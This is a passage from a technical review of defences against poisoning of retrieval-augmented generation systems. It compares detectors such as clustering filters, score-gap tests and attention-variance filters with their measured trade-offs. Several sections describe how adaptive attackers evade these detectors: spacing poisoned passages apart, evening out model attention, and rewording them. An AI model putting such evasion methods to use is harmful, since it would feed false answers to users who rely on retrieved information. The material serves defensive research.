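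Thornton then let the attacker optimise for keywords as well as embeddings. Both documents returned to the results in all 25 trials at each setting. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44%, because a successful attack also had to keep the documents out of the results for most harmless questions. By that definition, the original attack on embeddings alone succeeded in only 3 of 50 cases (6%). The adaptive attack on the hybrid system therefore did better than the simple attack on the undefended one, although it was tested on an easier corpus of only 2,000 documents.

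Hybrid retrieval, which scores keyword matches as well as embedding similarity, is a good defence against text that only an embedding model would match to the question. It probably does little against black-box PoisonedRAG passages, which contain the question word for word and so score well on both.

The same caution applies to Thornton's result on FEVER, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, where none of 25 attacks succeeded under any retrieval method. The test used a sample of 2,000 of the 96,561 articles, and the system retrieved both poisoned documents every time. The attacks failed the stealth requirement because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless questions. An encyclopaedia contains little about bypassing a company's login system, so the planted pages may have been the closest match to any question on the subject. A user who asked the target question would still have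 received the poisoned documents, although Thornton concludes that the corpus itself is the defence.

Conspicuous documents are at least easier to detect, and Thornton's detectors did much better on Wikipedia than on the security forum. The table gives the best F1-score for each:

| What the detector measures | FEVER Wikipedia | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Rare keywords | 0.400 | 0.010 |
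| Distance from the corpus's average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that unusually often appear together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval by sensitive rather than ordinary questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

A detector that worked on a public benchmark may not work on a company's own documents. Words like "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopaedia but are common on a security forum. The best detector on both corpora used information about the questions, as Pathak and Sharma's monitor does. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, that detector caught two thirds of the poison on Wikipedia and only a sixth on the forum.

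The language model can act as a layer too. Thornton ran 15 scenarios on each of five models, and the attack succeeded 7 times with GPT-5.3 and 14 times with Llama 4. Training a model to refuse dangerous instructions may explain part of that gap, but it wouldn't help a model detect a passage that gives the wrong year for a bridge.

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defenses, RAGPart and RAGMask, that change what the retriever compares with the question. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, typically five, and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of every combination of three, searches each of the ten resulting versions of the corpus, and keeps the documents that appear most often. Text added to match one question affects only some of the fragments, so averaging dilutes its effect. RAGMask works on the documents that a normal search returns. It hides one short stretch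 of text at a time and deletes the stretch if hiding it sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. It then ranks the documents again.

The attacks in these tests took irrelevant documents and added text to get them retrieved. When the added text was the question itself, between 63% and 78% of attacks on Natural Questions placed a poisoned document in the results, depending on the retriever. RAGPart reduced this to 3% or less, and RAGMask to between 4% and 9%. But both defences made ordinary retrieval worse. With Contriever as the retriever, the share of questions for which the system found at least one correct document fell from 78% to 54% under RAGPart and to 69% under RAGMask. With ANCE, it fell from 55% to 18% under RAGPart and to 35% under RAGMask.

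Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that neither method can stop a false document that is naturally relevant to the question, such as one stating that the capital of France is Berlin. They believe no retrieval-stage defence can, because retrievers measure relevance and not truth. This exception is large because plain false claims with no added text often ranked high enough to be retrieved in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

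### Provenance and revocation

Checking where a document came from doesn't depend on how it reads. It requires a way to verify sources, such as signed documents or authenticated accounts, a rule for which sources to trust, and good records. The system built by Xu and colleagues stores each vector with its source, document version, upload batch and the document it was cut from.

A provenance check establishes who supplied a document and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. An employee with valid credentials, or an outsider who has stolen them, can sign a false document and it will pass. Xu and colleagues cite RAGShield, a system for government documents, in which an insider with valid signing keys succeeded as often against provenance checks alone as against no defence. Wikipedia has a milder version of this problem, since trusting the site means trusting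 whoever last edited the page. Xu and colleagues therefore require a new document to pass a check on its content as well as its source.

Provenance records are more useful after someone discovers an attack, because they let the operator remove everything connected to it. In Xu and colleagues' test, revoking a whole source removed all the poison but also about 83% of the clean documents. Revoking a single upload batch removed about 43% of the clean documents, and revoking only the affected items removed none. Revoking individual items works only if the operator knows exactly which ones are bad.

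### Making new documents wait

An operator can also keep a new document out of search results until it has passed its checks. Xu and colleagues tested this when the checking system had a backlog. With no checks, their test queries retrieved poisoned documents a median of 49 times. When documents became visible immediately and the checks ran later, the median was 34. Checking first reduced it to zero, but clean documents took 6.3 seconds to appear.

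One proposed compromise lets documents appear within 3 milliseconds but removes them after a deadline unless they have passed the checks. With a one-second deadline, poisoned retrievals fell to 7. In every run, all six clean documents also disappeared because they reached the deadline unchecked, and those that returned had typically been missing for about five seconds. The operator needs a scheduler that runs separately from the checks, so that a backlog can't postpone the deadline, and a record of each document's status that every search uses.

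A six-second wait would be acceptable almost anywhere, but these figures come from tests with a checker that never made a mistake. When Xu and colleagues used their own content detector's decisions instead, 38 poisoned documents passed in each run of 300 uploads, and all were still visible at the end. Delay gives a detector time to work but doesn't make it more accurate. If the operator relies on human reviewers instead, new documents could wait hours or days, which would defeat the purpose of a system meant to supply current information.

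### The supporters' reply: other layers are expensive

Supporters of detection can answer that each of these layers adds computation or reduces accuracy or openness, while an embedding check takes very little computation. The embedding detector that Kumar and Sahaym timed took well under a millisecond per question, and Pathak and Sharma's group checks took 0.29 milliseconds per document, about a tenth of the time needed to insert it into the index.

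Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, provide a comparison for defences that work at retrieval time. Their own method, ProGRank, makes small random changes to the passages and the encoder, and lowers the rank of passages whose match with the question proves unstable. They compared it with GRADA, which also reranks passages, GMTP, which looks for improbable words, and RAGuard, which repeats its checks with one passage left out each time. Higher scores mean better answers when there is no attack:

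| Defence | Seconds per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.440 | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| GRADA | 0.9 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.251 |
| ProGRank | 4.7 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| GMTP | 14.6 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.245 |
| RAGuard | 118.2 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.235 |

Few users would wait two minutes for an answer. The faster defences lowered the HotpotQA score by around a third or more, and their results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. The third drawback is a loss of openness, because provenance rules shut out the unknown contributors that public wikis and support forums depend on.

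An embedding check takes so little computing time that an operator has no good reason to leave it out, provided that someone can deal with its false alarms. But its speed doesn't justify relying on it. Defences that take more computing time matter most for the passages that the check lets through.

This also limits the value of saving computation by running a heavier defence such as RobustRAG only when the embedding check raises an alarm, because an attacker who gets past the check would never face the second defence. It is safer to choose by subject. A hospital's system could isolate passages for every question about drug doses, flagged or not, and answer questions about parking in the ordinary way.

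## Whether several poisoned passages are easier or harder to spot than one

The first disagreement is over how a small number of poisoned passages affects detection. Supporters of detection expect passages written for one purpose to look alike, and aminerj relied on this similarity. Zhang and colleagues limited their attack to one passage partly because several are easier to notice. Critics reply that a single passage has no other poisoned passage to resemble, while five can fill the top-k and leave no clean passages to compare them with.

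Several poisoned passages are easier to spot than one for some detectors and harder for others, depending on what the detector compares each passage with. The number of passages makes no difference to a check that scores each document separately, such as Pathak and Sharma's gate, but it matters to filters that compare passages within a set. A filter that looks for near-copies needs at least two poisoned passages, while one that looks for outliers needs poisoned passages to be rare in the set.

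### Two filters that remove clusters

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, start from the resemblance among PoisonedRAG's passages, which share a question and a false answer and so lie close together in embedding space. TrustRAG's first stage searches the retrieved passages for such a group with K-means, a standard clustering method, set to find two clusters. K-means picks two centres, assigns each embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Each round lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the total

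Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is a passage's embedding and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

TrustRAG treats the tighter cluster as suspect. But K-means returns two clusters even when every passage is clean, so TrustRAG also checks word overlap before it deletes anything. It measures overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Two poisoned passages overlap heavily, while any other pair overlaps much less. If the overlap within the suspect cluster is low, TrustRAG keeps it. On Natural Questions with no poison present, K-means alone removed 47% of the clean passages, and the overlap check reduced that to 15%.

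*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) relies on the same resemblance. Its filter, RAGDefender, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then decides which ones. It has two ways of making the estimate.

For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the passages into two clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. It also picks out five key words, using a standard measure of how important a word is in a set of texts, and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If R is the number of passages retrieved and n is the size of the smaller cluster, the estimate N is

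N = n, if no more than half of the passages contain most of the key words

N = R − n, otherwise

The reasoning is that poisoned passages repeat the same words. If most passages share those words, the poison is probably the larger cluster.

Questions that combine facts from several articles need a different method, because the clean passages are on different subjects and don't form a cluster. For these questions, RAGDefender calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the other passages. N is the number of passages whose mean and median both exceed the overall values for the set. Kim and colleagues call this concentration.

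Given N, the second step lists the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as N passages can form (at least one). Each passage then receives the score

fᵢ = Σⱼ sim(i, j)²

summed over the listed pairs that contain it. RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the clustering method with a question about the capital of France. Four poisoned passages each name a wrong city, and a fifth passage is about Paris. The clusters have four members and one, so n = 1. Four of the five passages contain most of the key words, which gives N = 5 − 1 = 4. Four passages form six pairs, and the six most similar pairs are all among the poisoned passages, so the filter removes those four and keeps the one about Paris. The example is easy because the clean passage never uses the word "capital". A passage that plainly stated the right answer would have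 looked much more like the poisoned ones.

There is good evidence that poisoned passages resemble each other in this kind of attack. On MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among benign ones. Part of the difference comes from how they built the test. Each question had one passage with the answer and several only loosely related to it, so the benign passages were unlikely to be similar. Benign passages that all covered the same event, such as several news reports, would score higher than 0.309.

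RAGDefender works better when there are more poisoned passages, up to a point. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate averaged 10% across six models when poisoned and clean passages were equal in number, and 5% when poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by six to one. On HotpotQA, however, the rate reached 82% for one model when the ratio was 100 to 1.

### One passage makes no cluster

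Suppose only one passage is poisoned and RAGDefender's clustering correctly puts it in a cluster by itself, so that the estimated number of poisoned passages, N, is 1. Under RAGDefender's formulas, the second step then lists only the most similar pair of passages and removes one of the two. The poisoned passage probably isn't in that pair, because a passage alone in its cluster is unlike the others, so the filter is likely to delete a clean passage instead.

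The concentration method has a better chance of catching a single poisoned passage. A poisoned passage very close to the question may lie between clean passages on different sides of the question, which would give it an above-average similarity to all of them. Kim and colleagues report one test with a single poisoned passage, on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, in which the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the defence in place. They don't give the success rate without the defence for that test, so it is hard to tell how much the filter helped.

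TrustRAG deliberately leaves a lone passage alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a single poisoned passage was scattered among the clean ones in embedding space, and they designed the overlap check to keep mixed clusters so that the filter wouldn't discard clean text along with it. The work then falls to a second stage, in which the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the retrieved passages and answers from whichever it judges more reliable. These are the results on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved and Llama 3.1 8B giving the answers:

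| Poisoned passages injected | F1-score of the filter | Attack success, no defence | Filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.849 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.943 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.926 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.975 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The filter is almost useless when there is one poisoned passage and very good when there are two. Its F1-score for a single passage is too low for detection to explain the fall from 73% to 50%, which probably comes from some other difference between the two set-ups. The second stage, which isn't outlier detection, stops most single-passage attacks. It relies on the model being able to answer correctly without retrieval, which this model did for 70% of these questions.

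### Score gaps fail in the opposite direction

A filter can also use the retrieval scores. One poisoned passage often scores far above the clean ones, which leaves a gap between them and spreads the scores out. Dahal and Xiong tested a score-gap detector and a score-dispersion detector. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1% of 500 clean questions, and the system declined to answer any question that a detector flagged.

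The table shows how many of the answers containing the attacker's target the score-gap detector stopped, out of 100 questions per test:

| Model and benchmark | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

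With Llama 3 8B, the dispersion detector gave the same results on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it caught 36 of 64 cases with one poisoned passage and 1 of 92 with five.

Five similarity scores are enough to see why. In this invented example, the clean passages for a question score 0.78, 0.73, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67, and each poisoned passage pushes the lowest of them out of the top five. The gap here is the largest drop between neighbouring scores, and dispersion is the standard deviation:

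| Poisoned passages | The five scores | Largest drop | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78, 0.73, 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.97, 0.78, 0.73, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.78, 0.73, 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95, 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

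A detector that flags any drop above 0.10 catches every attack in the table except the last, where no clean passage is left to create a drop. If the detector measured only the drop from first place to second, two poisoned passages would be enough to defeat it. Dahal and Xiong tested one and five poisoned passages out of five, so their results don't show how their detectors would do with two, three or four.

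A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the collapse. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of both detectors fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage to 0.46 with five, and even a threshold that flagged about 20% of clean questions would have stopped no more than 4 of the 96 answers. Dahal and Xiong also ruled out unequal token limits as the explanation. In the main experiment, the encoder read up to 512 tokens of each poisoned passage but only 128 of each clean one, which might have made the poison stand out. With the same limit for both, the score-gap detector still went from stopping 65 of 66 answers with one poisoned passage to stopping 0 of 95 with five.

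The score-gap detector's success with one passage, 59 of 60, also doesn't extend to every setting. When the single passage was designed to work only in combination with genuine evidence, the detector stopped 10 of 27 target answers. When the encoder was changed from Contriever to BGE-base, it stopped none of 18. A single passage is easy to catch when it scores far above its neighbours, but an attack can succeed without such a high score.

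### Masking and the breakdown point

Several outliers in a sample can make one another harder to detect, an effect statisticians call masking. They pull the average towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, so each looks less extreme than it would alone. The effect is severe in small samples. In a sample of n values, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, if the standard deviation is calculated with the usual sample formula. For n = 5 that limit is 1.79, so the common rule of flagging values more than three standard deviations from the average cannot flag any of five retrieved passages.

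Suppose that all the clean passages have one score and all the poisoned ones have a higher score. The size of the difference cancels out, leaving these distances from the average:

| Poisoned passages among five | Distance of each poisoned score | Distance of each clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 standard deviations | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |

From three poisoned passages onwards, the clean ones look more unusual.

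Robust statistics replaces the average with estimates that a few bad values can't move far. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the sample that someone must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. Corrupting one value is enough for the average, while the median of five values withstands two bad values but not three. No estimate that shifts along with the data has a breakdown point above about half, because three scores near 0.97 and two near 0.70 could mean either three poisoned passages and two clean ones or three clean passages and two poisoned ones. A rule based only on the five scores must give the same result in both cases. So once most of the sample is bad, no rule that treats the majority as normal can recover. RobustRAG needs a clean majority among its useful passages for a similar reason.

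TrustRAG and RAGDefender avoid this limit by assuming that a tight group of passages is suspicious even when it is the majority, so they can work when four out of five passages are poisoned. But they can also mistake clean passages for poison when several sources report the same fact in similar words.

### The released filters on the original poison

The teams that built these filters also did most of the testing. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of both, unmodified, on the passages that Zou and colleagues had published for 100 Natural Questions targets. In one test the filter received ten passages, five poisoned and five clean. In the other it received only the five of these that Contriever ranked highest, which is closer to what the filters would receive in use. They ran each test with the target question at the start of every poisoned passage, as PoisonedRAG's code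 inserts it, and again without it:

| Filter and passages received | Question at the start? | Poison removed | Clean text removed | Poisoned passages left per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, ten | Yes | 99.6% | 12.2% | 0.02 |
| TrustRAG, ten | No | 98.0% | 12.2% | 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, top five | Yes | 99.0% | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| TrustRAG, top five | No | 85.0% | 7.7% | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender, ten | Yes | 88.4% | 5.2% | 0.58 |
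| RAGDefender, ten | No | 83.0% | 7.0% | 0.85 |
| RAGDefender, top five | Yes | 71.4% | 23.8% | 1.37 |
| RAGDefender, top five | No | 59.6% | 24.6% | 0.97 |

TrustRAG's 99.0% is weak evidence that it can distinguish poisoned passages from clean ones, because there were so few clean ones. With the question at the start, all five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left an empty context for 84 of the 100. Only 21 passages across all the questions were clean, so its 9.5% false-positive rate amounts to two passages.

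An empty context is much better than a false answer. But the model then has to answer from memory or decline, and an attacker who only wanted to keep a document from being used has succeeded. The accuracy figures that Zhou and colleagues report for their filter alone, with five poisoned passages, are mostly consistent with an empty context. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67% of Natural Questions and 77% of MS-MARCO questions correctly, close to the 70% and 75% it scored without retrieval. On HotpotQA, however, it scored 54% with the filter and 38% without retrieval.

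RAGDefender has the opposite problem when every passage is poisoned, because it always leaves at least one in place. Each of its two clusters contains at least one passage, so N can't exceed four out of five. The concentration method has the same limit, since the passages can't all be above their own average. Kim and colleagues assume that the retriever returns at least one benign passage, but for most of these questions it returned none. Since one poisoned passage is often enough for the attack to succeed, removing 71.4% of them may protect very few users.

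Deleting the question made little difference when the filters received all ten passages. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that both filters respond to the similarity among five passages written for one purpose, which remains after the question is deleted. In the top-five test, the deletion mattered because the retriever returned fewer poisoned passages, an average of 2.40 instead of 4.79, and smaller groups were harder to find.

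### Would opposite tests work together?

Since score tests fail when poison fills the results and cluster filters fail when there is only one poisoned passage, the obvious remedy is to run both. None of these studies has done so. Dahal and Xiong come closest, because they ran the score-gap detector and an adapted version of TrustRAG, with both its stages, on the same saved passages. These are the answers that still contained or endorsed the attacker's target under TrustRAG, out of 100 questions:

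| Benchmark and passages injected | Target string present, before and after | Judged to endorse it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 60 → 60 | 35 → 11 |
| HotpotQA, five | 96 → 32 | 77 → 9 |
| Natural Questions, one | 64 → 46 | 42 → 7 |
| Natural Questions, five | 92 → 14 | 59 → 2 |

Measured by string matching, TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, because it prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim without endorsing it. When only endorsed claims are counted, TrustRAG helped in all four tests. Running the score-gap detector before TrustRAG would probably eliminate most of the remaining HotpotQA cases with one passage. The detector missed half of the single-passage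 attacks on Natural Questions, so the gain there would be smaller.

The combination would also inherit the false positives of both parts. The score-gap detector wrongly flags about 1% of clean questions. With no poison present, TrustRAG's filter removed 15% of clean passages on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO. Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish how much TrustRAG harms ordinary answers, because their judge couldn't determine whether 147 of 200 answers on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions were correct.

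The lowest of the five scores might supplement the gap test with less computation. Dahal and Xiong also tested this score, and with five poisoned passages on HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.000, meaning that it ranked the attacks in exactly the wrong order. The detector looked for unusually low scores, but the lowest score in a fully poisoned set is unusually high, as in the last row of the toy example. Reversing the detector would have separated the attacks perfectly. The researchers didn't do so because choosing the direction after seeing the attack would tune the detector to that attack, but an operator can decide in advance to flag both extremes. This test isn't subject to the breakdown limit because it compares the set with past clean questions.

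An attacker who knew about any of these tests could try to evade it. Kim and colleagues tested attackers who tried to evade RAGDefender on MS-MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as clean ones. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time when the attackers made the poisoned passages less similar to each other, and 8% to 13% of the time when they reworded them, compared with 97% without the defence. These results are encouraging, but the attackers had only one filter to evade and kept the poison in the majority, where cluster filters are strongest. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

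An attacker facing both kinds of test could use fewer passages and place them less close to the question. Suppose two passages each have cosine c with the question and differ from it in directions perpendicular to each other. The cosine between them is c². At c = 0.97 this is 0.94, above the similarity threshold of 0.85 that Zhou and colleagues use, but at c = 0.80 it is only 0.64. In the toy example, two passages at 0.80 would still take the first two places, and the scores would be 0.80, 0.80, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.70. The largest drop is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.04, both the same as without poison, and the lowest score is only 0.03 higher than without it. Moving the passages away from the question both shrinks the score gap and makes them less similar to each other, so the two tests are less independent than they look, provided that such passages can still change the answer.

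## Whether poison strong enough to steer an answer must give itself away

Supporters and critics of detection also disagree about whether making poison stronger necessarily makes it easier to detect. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Through the Stealth Lens* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Suppose one of ten passages is poisoned and the other nine agree on the correct answer. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, the poisoned passage must have influenced it far more than any clean one. A defender who can measure influence can therefore find the poisoned passage, even if its text looks ordinary.

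### A guessing game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game with three players. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves the top-k from the clean corpus. The attacker, who knows the whole system, adds poisoned passages up to a fixed fraction ε of k, and the arbiter retrieves again. The defender then receives both sets in random order and guesses which one contains poison. Random guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

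advantage = | P(win) − ½ |

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage above τ. Perfect stealth means τ = 0.

The game is easier than an operator's real task, because an operator never has a clean copy of the same results to compare against. If the defender scores each set and picks the more suspicious one, the probability of winning is similar to an AUROC, except that each poisoned set is compared only with the clean set for the same question.

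The argument also rests on assumptions that Choudhary and colleagues list. The poison must be a minority of the retrieved passages and target a particular answer. The clean passages must agree on the correct answer, and at least two must support it. Zhang and colleagues' counts suggest that many questions would barely meet that last condition, if at all. The argument does not cover PoisonedRAG's standard attack, which fills all five places.

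### Measuring influence through attention

When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which helps determine how much that token contributes to the computation. Choudhary and colleagues average these weights over the whole model. If A[i, j] is the average weight that answer token i gives to input token j, the score of a passage z is

Score(z) = Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ Top(z)} A[i, j]

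Top(z) contains the passage's 5 or 10 most-attended tokens, or all of its tokens. Counting only a few tokens keeps long passages from scoring highly just because they are long. Each score is then converted into a percentage of the total for all k passages.

Clean passages tend to receive similar percentages of attention, but a poisoned passage receives more because of the words stating the target answer. This raises the variance. If ten passages receive 10% each, the variance is 0. If one receives 28% and the others 8% each, it is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36.

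The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) acts when the variance exceeds 26.2, which is the average variance of clean sets from one benchmark plus one standard deviation. It removes the passage with the highest percentage, recalculates, and repeats until the variance is low enough or it has removed a fraction ε of the passages. In the example, it removes the passage with 28% and then stops, because the other nine now have 11.1% each. The operator has to choose ε in advance, which means guessing how many passages the attacker added.

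### What the filter caught and what it cost

In the guessing game, a defender who picked the set with the higher variance won 78% of the time on average. This figure covers only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system. The win rate ranged from 99% down to 41%, which is worse than chance, depending on the model, attack, benchmark and number of tokens counted.

The filter's effect on answers was more impressive. The table gives attack success rates on the Wikipedia corpus with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, using the version of the filter that counts all tokens:

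| Model and benchmark | No defence | AV Filter | RobustRAG (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 75% | 14% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 50% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 66% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 48% | 26% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 58% | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 35% | 5% | 5% |

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so Choudhary and colleagues calculated the attention scores with Mistral-7B. The good results suggest that an operator can protect a closed model by running a small open one beside it. In a separate test with web search results, running the filter before RobustRAG cut the average attack success rate to 1.2%.

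The filter's main weakness is false alarms. In 9% to 36% of clean sets, it removed at least one passage. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because losing one clean passage seldom changes an answer. With web search results, accuracy without an attack fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points on average. The loss could be much larger on Wikipedia. Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43% when the filter counted only the five most-attended tokens, though the reported accuracy didn't change when it counted all tokens.

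Choudhary and colleagues also built adaptive attacks, giving the attacker full access to the model and the other retrieved passages. The attacker adjusted the poisoned passage to keep the target answer likely while evening out the model's attention. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. Each attack success rate was measured on 20 questions, so 35% is 7 successes, and an ordinary attack had already worked on most of those questions. The adaptive attacks took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours of computing per question on average.

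This is good evidence that evading the filter took a long time with the search methods they used. But it doesn't establish a minimum time for evasion, since a better method might be faster. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide the influence so well that no practical computation would find it.

### Activations, entropy and the model's own output

Attention is only one of the signals a defender can read while the model works. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, use activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. They record them at the last input token, just before the answer begins, and train a second neural network on labelled examples of correct and poisoned answers. Training uses three examples at a time: an anchor a, an example s of the same kind and an example o of the other kind. It minimises

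L = max( dist(a, s) − dist(a, o) + m, 0 )

which reaches zero once o is further from the anchor than s by at least the margin m. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across five models and three benchmarks, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false-positive rates of 0.1% to 7%. It did nearly as well when only one of five passages was poisoned, detecting 97% to 99% with false-positive rates of 2% to 5%.

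But the test was unusually clean because it compared only correct answers based on accurate text with target answers based on poison, leaving out ordinary mistakes and attacks that the model resisted. RevPRAG is also a classifier trained on known attacks rather than an outlier detector, and a new kind of poison could look different. RevPRAG judges the answer, so the operator still has to find the passage responsible.

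In August 2026, *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues) retested RevPRAG on questions that combine several facts, with two of five documents poisoned. RevPRAG's AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. Part of the drop may be because the test counted every poisoned set, including those where the attack failed, which RevPRAG was not designed to recognise.

Their own detector, D-SCAN, measures how evenly the model spreads its attention. For each document, it adds up the attention from the answer and divides by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K, which add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

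H = − Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ

When attention is split equally among five documents, its entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If two poisoned documents receive 40% each and three clean ones share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues call this fall "attention collapse". D-SCAN combines entropy with related measures in a linear classifier, which needs labelled examples of poisoned documents for training.

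D-SCAN's AUROC across three benchmarks was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times, and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to judge the context gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, but three other models did much worse. The choice of questions probably helped D-SCAN, because correct answers draw on several documents, so attention is naturally spread out when the context is clean. The contrast with poisoned contexts should be smaller for questions that one page can answer.

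Both methods require examples of poison. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, March 2026) tested whether simple outlier detection could work without them. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Levi made up to ten combinations of five clean passages and asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarise each combination. Levi used three measurements of the output as references: the last layer's activations, an embedding of the summary, and a score based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Levi then replaced one to three of the five passages with poison and used Grubbs's test to check whether any measurement had become an outlier. With ten references, the test puts the limit about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

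The test caught 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned combinations and missed 486, or 19.5%. The entropy score alone caught all 2,010, so the other two measurements added nothing to the total. Asking the target question instead of requesting a summary gave the same total. Levi concludes that the defender doesn't need to know the target question, but the test compared each poisoned set with clean passages already grouped by question.

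Levi did not measure false positives, so the detection rate can't be judged yet. Ten references are very few for embeddings with 768 dimensions. If the points are independent and have the same spread, a new clean point will typically lie about 11% further from the average of the ten references than they do. The test might therefore flag many clean summaries.

Levi also disagrees with Ren and colleagues about how poison affects the model's confidence. Levi attributes the change in the entropy score to greater uncertainty, while Ren and colleagues found that poisoned answers were more confident and more consistent across repeated runs. Levi's test flags departures in both directions, so its counts don't show whether confidence rose or fell. An operator who looked only for low-confidence answers could miss most attacks.

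These methods also differ in how much access the defender needs:

| Method | What it reads | Access needed | Labelled poison needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV Filter | Attention | Weights of the model or of a separate open one | No |
| RevPRAG | Activations | Model weights | Yes |
| D-SCAN | Attention | Model weights | Yes |
| Levi, activations | Last layer | Model weights | No |
| Levi, entropy | Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | No |
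| Levi, output embeddings | Generated text | Ordinary use of the model | No |

### A decisive correct passage has the same influence

The argument that poison must exert unusual influence is strongest when the attacker faces plenty of opposition. As a rough model, suppose that each passage adds some weight to the answer it supports and the answer with the most weight wins:

| Correct passages | Poisoned passages | Weight each poisoned passage needs, relative to a correct one |
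|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | More than 4 |
| 2 | 1 | More than 2 |
| 1 | 1 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 2 | More than 1 |
| 1 | 4 | More than 0.25 |

In the first row, a poisoned passage needs exceptional influence to steer the answer. The experiments in *One Shot Dominance* are consistent with this: plainly edited documents rarely outweighed a large majority of correct ones unless the attacker added signs of authority. In the lower rows, a poisoned passage can steer the answer with no more influence than a correct passage has. Attackers can often choose such questions, or create them by pushing correct passages out of the top-k.

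High influence is also normal for a correct passage when it is the only one that answers the question. If nine pages mention a new drug and a tenth gives its dose, the model should rely on the tenth to answer a question about the dose. In the earlier arithmetic, a correct passage with 28% of the attention produces the same variance of 36, so the filter deletes it. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove correct passages when very few contain the answer.

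The filter's false alarms suggest that concentrated attention is common without any poison. On Natural Questions, the filter removed a passage from 36% of clean sets of web search results. Most of these removals were harmless, since Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 62% to 58%. But other passages or the model's training could often supply the answer to these benchmark questions. Neither would help if the filter removed a new page that was the only source for a fact.

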